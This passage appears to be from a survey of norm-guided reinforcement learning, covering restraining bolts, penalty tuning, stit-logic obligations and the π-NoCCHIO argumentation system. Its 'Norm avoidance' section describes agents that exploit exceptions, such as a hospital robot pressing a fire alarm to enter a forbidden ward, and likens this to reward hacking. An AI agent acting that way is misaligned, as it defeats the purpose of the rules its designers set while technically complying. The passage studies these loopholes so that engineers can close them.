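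The penalties for that merchant were 5 points for entering danger and 120 for failing to unload during an attack. It unloaded in the first area and avoided the second. These penalties do not reflect how serious the violations are. The 5-point penalty is probably enough to keep the merchant out of the second area only because entering also means losing its goods or taking the 120-point penalty.

The bolt handled a deadline as well. One norm required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, with the violation formula

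F(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

and a penalty of 50. The merchant learned to take a shorter and less profitable route. Each automaton fits in a table, so training needs no theorem prover.

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, which becomes harder as norms are added. Suppose a more important norm conflicts with the tree rule, and breaking the more important norm would earn the merchant 200 points and avoid a tree penalty of 104. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for breaking that norm must be above 304. If someone later raises the tree penalty, this minimum rises too.

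In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each norm as a separate objective. They identify trial-and-error tuning as the obstacle to enforcing norms in a fixed order of importance, and introduce ordered normative restraining bolts to replace that tuning. The 2024 paper had already suggested that multi-objective methods could calculate the smallest penalties that ensure compliance and make norms easier to revise.

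### Obligations on a whole policy

The methods described so far express a norm as a number and leave the agent to work out how to act on it. Engineers can also state obligations about the policy itself and accept an improved policy only if it still meets them. Stit ("sees to it that") logic suits such obligations, since it distinguishes what an agent brings about by its choices from what merely happens.

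The distinction matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot must see to it that a patient gets medicine, but it leaves the medicine in the corridor, where a nurse happens to find it and takes it to the patient. The patient gets the medicine, but the robot has not seen to it, and a log of the outcome would show no failure.

Probabilistic model checking can test obligations of this kind by using an MDP and a policy to calculate how likely the policy is to bring about the required result. If a proposed change to the policy would earn more reward but violate an obligation, engineers can reject it before the agent acts on it. This check gives firmer assurance than a penalty, but like a shield, it requires an accurate model of the environment.

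### Advisors with different interests

All these methods assume that someone has settled which norms apply and when. Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, deals with cases in which several parties have a say in this. Alcaraz compares a learning agent that will do anything for a reward to Pinocchio, and the conscience that tells it what is right to Jiminy Cricket. He calls the resulting system π-NoCCHIO, where π stands for the agent's policy and "No" for "normative".

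π-NoCCHIO builds on norm-guided learning and two other designs, Jiminy and AJAR. Jiminy uses the arguments of stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, to work out which actions the agent may take in a given situation. AJAR scores an agent's behaviour and combines the score with the task reward. In π-NoCCHIO, a symbolic reasoning engine determines whether a norm has to be respected in the current context, and the agent learns through reinforcement learning to act accordingly.

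The reasoning uses formal argumentation, in which arguments can attack one another and an argument stands if every attack on it fails. For example, the user's advisor might argue that a ban on speeding should not apply because a passenger urgently needs a hospital. The police advisor might reply that the road leads past a school at closing time. If this reply stands, it defeats the user's argument and the ban applies again. A defeasible norm base could represent the same exceptions, but here each argument belongs to a stakeholder, so people can check whose reasons prevailed.

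Alcaraz notes that it can be difficult to identify by hand all the arguments for suspending or restoring a norm, so the thesis includes an algorithm that extracts them automatically. The agent learns to obey a norm where it should not apply if the algorithm misses an exception, and to ignore the norm if the algorithm invents one.

### Norm avoidance

If a norm has an exception, a learning agent may be able to bring about the condition under which the exception applies. The agent then breaks no norm, but its behaviour defeats the norm's purpose. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

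Suppose a hospital robot may not enter a ward unless the fire alarm is ringing. The ward is a short cut, and the robot can reach the alarm button. Going around the ward has an expected return of 60, while pressing the button and going through has an expected return of 75. The norm base counts neither plan as a violation, so Q_N is 0 for both. Lexicographic choice therefore selects pressing the button for its higher return, even though it gives norms absolute priority over the task.

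The merchant's permission to cut a tree when it has no wood creates a similar loophole. The merchant earns points for extracting wood, so it could dump its wood on the ground and cut another tree. In Neufeld and colleagues' game, a penalty for unloading outside the market discourages this, but a smaller penalty might not.

Neufeld had already raised a related question about conflicting norms in the 2022 paper. A driver who speeds to take a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty, although one norm gives way to another. An agent might deserve a penalty, however, if its own actions created the conflict. Norm-guided learning treats both as compliant, and Neufeld left the distinction for later work.

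Alcaraz tests remedies for norm avoidance in settings that differ in three respects, all of which matter for the hospital robot:

- **Who switches the norm off.** If a nurse presses the alarm, the robot may use the exception as intended.
- **Whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists.** A robot that could have gone around the ward has less excuse than one whose only route leads through it.
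- **Whether the agent has a second goal that switches the norm off as a side effect.** The robot's duties might include testing the alarm.

A simple ban is too crude in the last case, because a robot forbidden to press the button cannot test the alarm. Engineers could instead write the exception so that it applies only when someone else has raised the alarm. The robot could then test the alarm without gaining access to the ward.

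A runtime filter does not prevent norm avoidance either. The supervisor would allow the robot to press the button and then enter the ward while the alarm is ringing. Looking ahead would not help, because the robot's plan is safe under the specification G(ward → alarm), so a maximally permissive shield has to allow it.

Whether the agent learned with the norm in force matters more. A robot trained only on its task could always walk through the ward, so it had no reason to learn about the alarm. If engineers add a filter afterwards, the robot might press the button by accident but would not seek it out. A robot trained behind a shield or with penalties finds the ward closed and can learn that the alarm opens it. Combining norm-guided training with a supervisor therefore does not remove the problem, because the supervisor would allow the trick the agent learned in training.

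Engineers have to correct the norm itself, whichever method enforces it. For the hospital robot, this means recording who raised the alarm. A safety automaton needs additional states, a supervisor needs a fact that persists from step to step, and a restraining bolt needs a different violation formula. The engineers also have to anticipate how the robot could cause an alarm. If the record covers only the button, a robot that sets off a smoke detector can still take the shortcut.
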